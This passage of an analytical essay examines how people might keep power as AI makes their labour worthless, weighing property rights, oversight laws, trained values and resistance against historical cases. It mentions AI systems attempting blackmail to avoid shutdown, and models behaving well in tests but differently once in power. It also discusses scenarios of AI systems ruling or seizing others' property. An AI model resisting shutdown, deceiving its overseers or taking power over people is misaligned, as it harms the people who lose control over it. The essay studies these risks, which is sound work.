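The essay suggests giving each citizen part of a cryptographic key, a secret code that the AI systems would need before they accepted an order. No single person could paralyse the country, but millions acting together could withhold their consent. Rulers would then still need people's cooperation, as they have until now. The essay does not explain how to build such a system and predicts that it would work only within one country.

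AI would make it much easier to discover abuse, but the League of Nations also learned of abuses and could not punish them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends laws that require people to oversee critical decisions, but warns that companies would have strong incentives to evade them and that countries without such laws might grow faster. thezvi doubts that the overseers would achieve much, because they would know that the AI systems made better decisions and that arguing with them could get the overseers fired. The overseers might also be unable to understand the decisions they reviewed, a problem the Protector in Berbice did not have with the complaints he dismissed.

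If AI systems ruled, the only possible overseers would be other AI systems, or people who could still switch the rulers off. Other AI systems might be strong enough to penalize the rulers, but they would need a reason to do so on people's behalf.

### Property and votes without valuable labour

Some people expect existing law to hold. A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that people would not have to rely on anyone's generosity, because states collect taxes by force and voters choose who runs the state. On this view, labour's 60 per cent share of income is not the main reason American democracy survives. Democracy might be stable even if work had no value, because it has a better way of choosing successors than a monarchy and gives challengers less claim to legitimacy.

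The commenter adds that owners depend on the law too. A billionaire cannot defend his factories himself, so he relies on legal titles and expects the police to respect them, just as voters expect officials to count their ballots. If AI made formal authority stronger, it could help a government tax the owners as much as it helped the owners resist.

The essay replies that titles and ballots rest on mutual need, and that if that need disappeared, they might survive only through inertia. thezvi puts less weight on taxes than *Gradual Disempowerment* does, because people who pay little tax already have a vote. He thinks people have influence mainly because they could rebel or stop working.

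The Cherokee case shows that a right can fail when nobody will enforce it, and Kuwait shows that a state can revoke the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. But pensioners in rich democracies have kept most of what the law promised them. This gives the optimists some support, although pensioners' children and grandchildren still work and fight for the state.

#### Whether owning capital would protect people

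Beren Millidge argued in January 2025 that owning capital will not keep people in power. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, his example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. This could happen without the aristocrats losing their land. Suppose a family owns 1 per cent of an economy, and its wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while the economy grows by 20 per cent. After twenty years the family is almost 50 per cent richer, but owns only about 0.04 per cent of the economy.

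This argument is stronger about power than about survival. Aristocrats lost much of their influence, but few starved, and some grew richer from coal and city rents. People who owned a broad mix of shares could also keep up with new industries better than a family that owned only farmland.

The aristocrats were safe largely because the new rich also owned property and wanted courts to protect it. AI systems might want property law for the same reason, but they could choose to protect only one another's property, as Georgia's settlers did when they respected one another's land titles while taking the Cherokee's land. Property law would also do little for people who never had property, unless a government gave them a share.

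#### Whether AI systems should have rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if AI systems could own property and make contracts. Without such rights, each side may have reason to attack first. In an invented example, people and AI systems each get a payoff of 3 if they leave each other alone. A side that attacks alone gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

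Now suppose the two sides can trade, and trade is worth another 4 to each. Peace then gives each side 7, more than it could get by attacking a peaceful partner. Fear could still start a war, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. But both sides now have a reason to reassure each other.

In the same example, if people's contribution shrinks until trade with them is worth only 1 to the AI systems, the systems get 4 from peace and 5 from attacking. The case for AI rights therefore depends on people staying useful, or on war staying harmful to the systems for some other reason.

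Courts would also need someone to punish. An AI system can copy itself, merge with others or vanish, so a court may not know which system did the harm. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose companies owned by people and run by AI systems. Each company would hold property, including the computing power its AI managers needed, and would sign its actions with a secure digital certificate. Managers that wanted to keep these resources would have reason to avoid paying damages, so damages could serve as the penalty F in the deterrence condition.

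The proposal suits a world where people still run the courts. Giving AI systems property makes them easier to punish while they are weak, but it also gives them a lawful way to grow stronger, perhaps strong enough to ignore a court's judgment. The proposal would do nothing against systems that could do that. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends nearly the opposite, listing limits on AI ownership of assets among its possible remedies.

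### Values put in by training

Developers can try to train concern for people directly into AI systems. They train a model on text, then reward or correct its answers to make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. If this works, it could protect people who have nothing to trade and no court to turn to, as a ruler's sincere sense of religious duty sometimes did.

Training an AI system differs from converting a king in several ways. A missionary met a king who already had ambitions and needed revenue, whereas developers shape a model's aims while those aims are forming. The king's faith might die with him, but developers can copy a model exactly. They can also test a model in thousands of invented situations before giving it any responsibility.

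Developers cannot be sure what aims they have given an AI system. Arbel and colleagues write that these aims emerge from the system's training, instructions and memories in ways that nobody fully controls. They also cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. People could at least watch a king for years to see whether he meant the faith he professed, while a model might behave well in tests and differently once it had power.

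*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes three ways to bring AI systems and people into agreement. People could force their values on the systems, the systems could discover the same values for themselves, or the two sides could accept a contract that benefits both. Sekatskaya argues that force gives capable systems a reason to deceive the people controlling them, and she recommends the contract.

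Her objection to force resembles the problem with beliefs that popes enforced on kings, which lasted only while the kings feared the pope. The objection applies less well to values that training has made a system's own, because a new model, unlike a king before the missionary arrived, may have no earlier aims to suppress. The contract she prefers would face the commitment problem again, because people could not make the AI systems keep it once the systems were stronger.

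If people rule through AI, values of this kind help only if they include a willingness to disobey. An AI soldier that always obeys is only as safe as the person who commands it. One that refused to fire on a peaceful crowd would protect people as a human soldier's conscience can, and might do so more reliably. But a ruler who controlled its training could remove that refusal, so citizens would need some way to find out whether this had happened.

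#### Whether kind values would last

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that decision-makers who resist competitive pressure lose out to those who do not. AI systems that spend resources on people could lose out in the same way, and how quickly would depend on how much they spent.

Suppose two groups of AI systems start with equal wealth, but one grows more slowly because it cares for people. If that group grows by 4.9 per cent a year and the other by 5, the caring group still has about 48 per cent of their combined wealth after a century. If the caring group grows by only 4 per cent, it has about 28 per cent. Care that slows growth only slightly could therefore survive slow competition for a long time. A rival that attacked would be more dangerous than one that merely grew faster, since even a small disadvantage can decide a war.

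AI systems might also come to believe that caring for people is wrong. Duvenaud suggests to Wiblin that the land and energy one family uses could run millions of digital minds, so keeping the family alive might come to look selfish. A ruler who sincerely held this view might be harder on people than one who cared only about wealth, as Egypt's pious caliphs seem to have been harder on Christians.

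In the past, a belief that destroyed the people who held it tended to die out with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that this limit would disappear if AI systems could hold and spread the belief themselves.

### Acting while people still have leverage

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, describing how each change makes the next one worse but leaving out the resistance that could slow or reverse the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm labourers in the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

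He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and might soften the loss of jobs, while China's government could control how companies use AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts a global and permanent loss of influence, so all these paths would have to lead to that same outcome. Competition between countries could cause that, but the paper does not show that it must.

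Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by people expecting powerful AI, possibly before anyone has built it. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, people who believe AI will make them powerless might force governments to restrict it, and so prevent what they feared.

This is a gap in the argument, but resistance does not always succeed. British troops suppressed the machine-breakers, and the textile machines spread. The farm riots achieved more because they helped the cause of electoral reform. Jedlička accepts that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

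Timing matters because people have most of their leverage now. They still do most of the work, fill the armies and elect many of the governments that could set rules for AI. thezvi warns that a "gradual" loss of this leverage may take only a few years, whereas Highland landlords took decades to stop needing their tenants.

People could also use their leverage in ways that make them lose it sooner. Workers who strike only for higher pay today might give employers another reason to automate, just as workers leaving the South in the 1940s gave cotton growers a reason to mechanize. Rules about who may command an AI army, or a lasting public share in AI companies, might protect people for longer. Jha's account of India's old trading ports suggests that institutions can outlast the need that created them.

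### Where the historical comparison breaks down

The historical cases can show how treatment changes as a people's usefulness falls, but none shows what happens when a ruler needs nobody at all. Even the Nazi officials who murdered asylum patients needed doctors and nurses to do it, and their government worried about what Catholics would think.

The dependents in those cases also shared the world with people who were better off. Displaced cotton workers could move to Chicago, and the Meru could send a spokesman to New York. If AI systems ruled everywhere, dependent people would have no stronger group of people elsewhere to turn to.

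A warning like Bishop Galen's can worry human rulers because they know they may fall ill and will grow old. It would mean nothing to an AI ruler, though it might still move a person who ruled through AI and had parents or children to protect.

Some of the differences favour people. An AI-run economy might be richer than any Highland chief or Qing emperor, so feeding everyone could take a far smaller share of the ruler's wealth. People may also have more say in the character of an AI ruler than subjects had in the character of theirs. Tutors tried to teach princes to be merciful, but they had one pupil at a time and could not start again if the lessons failed.
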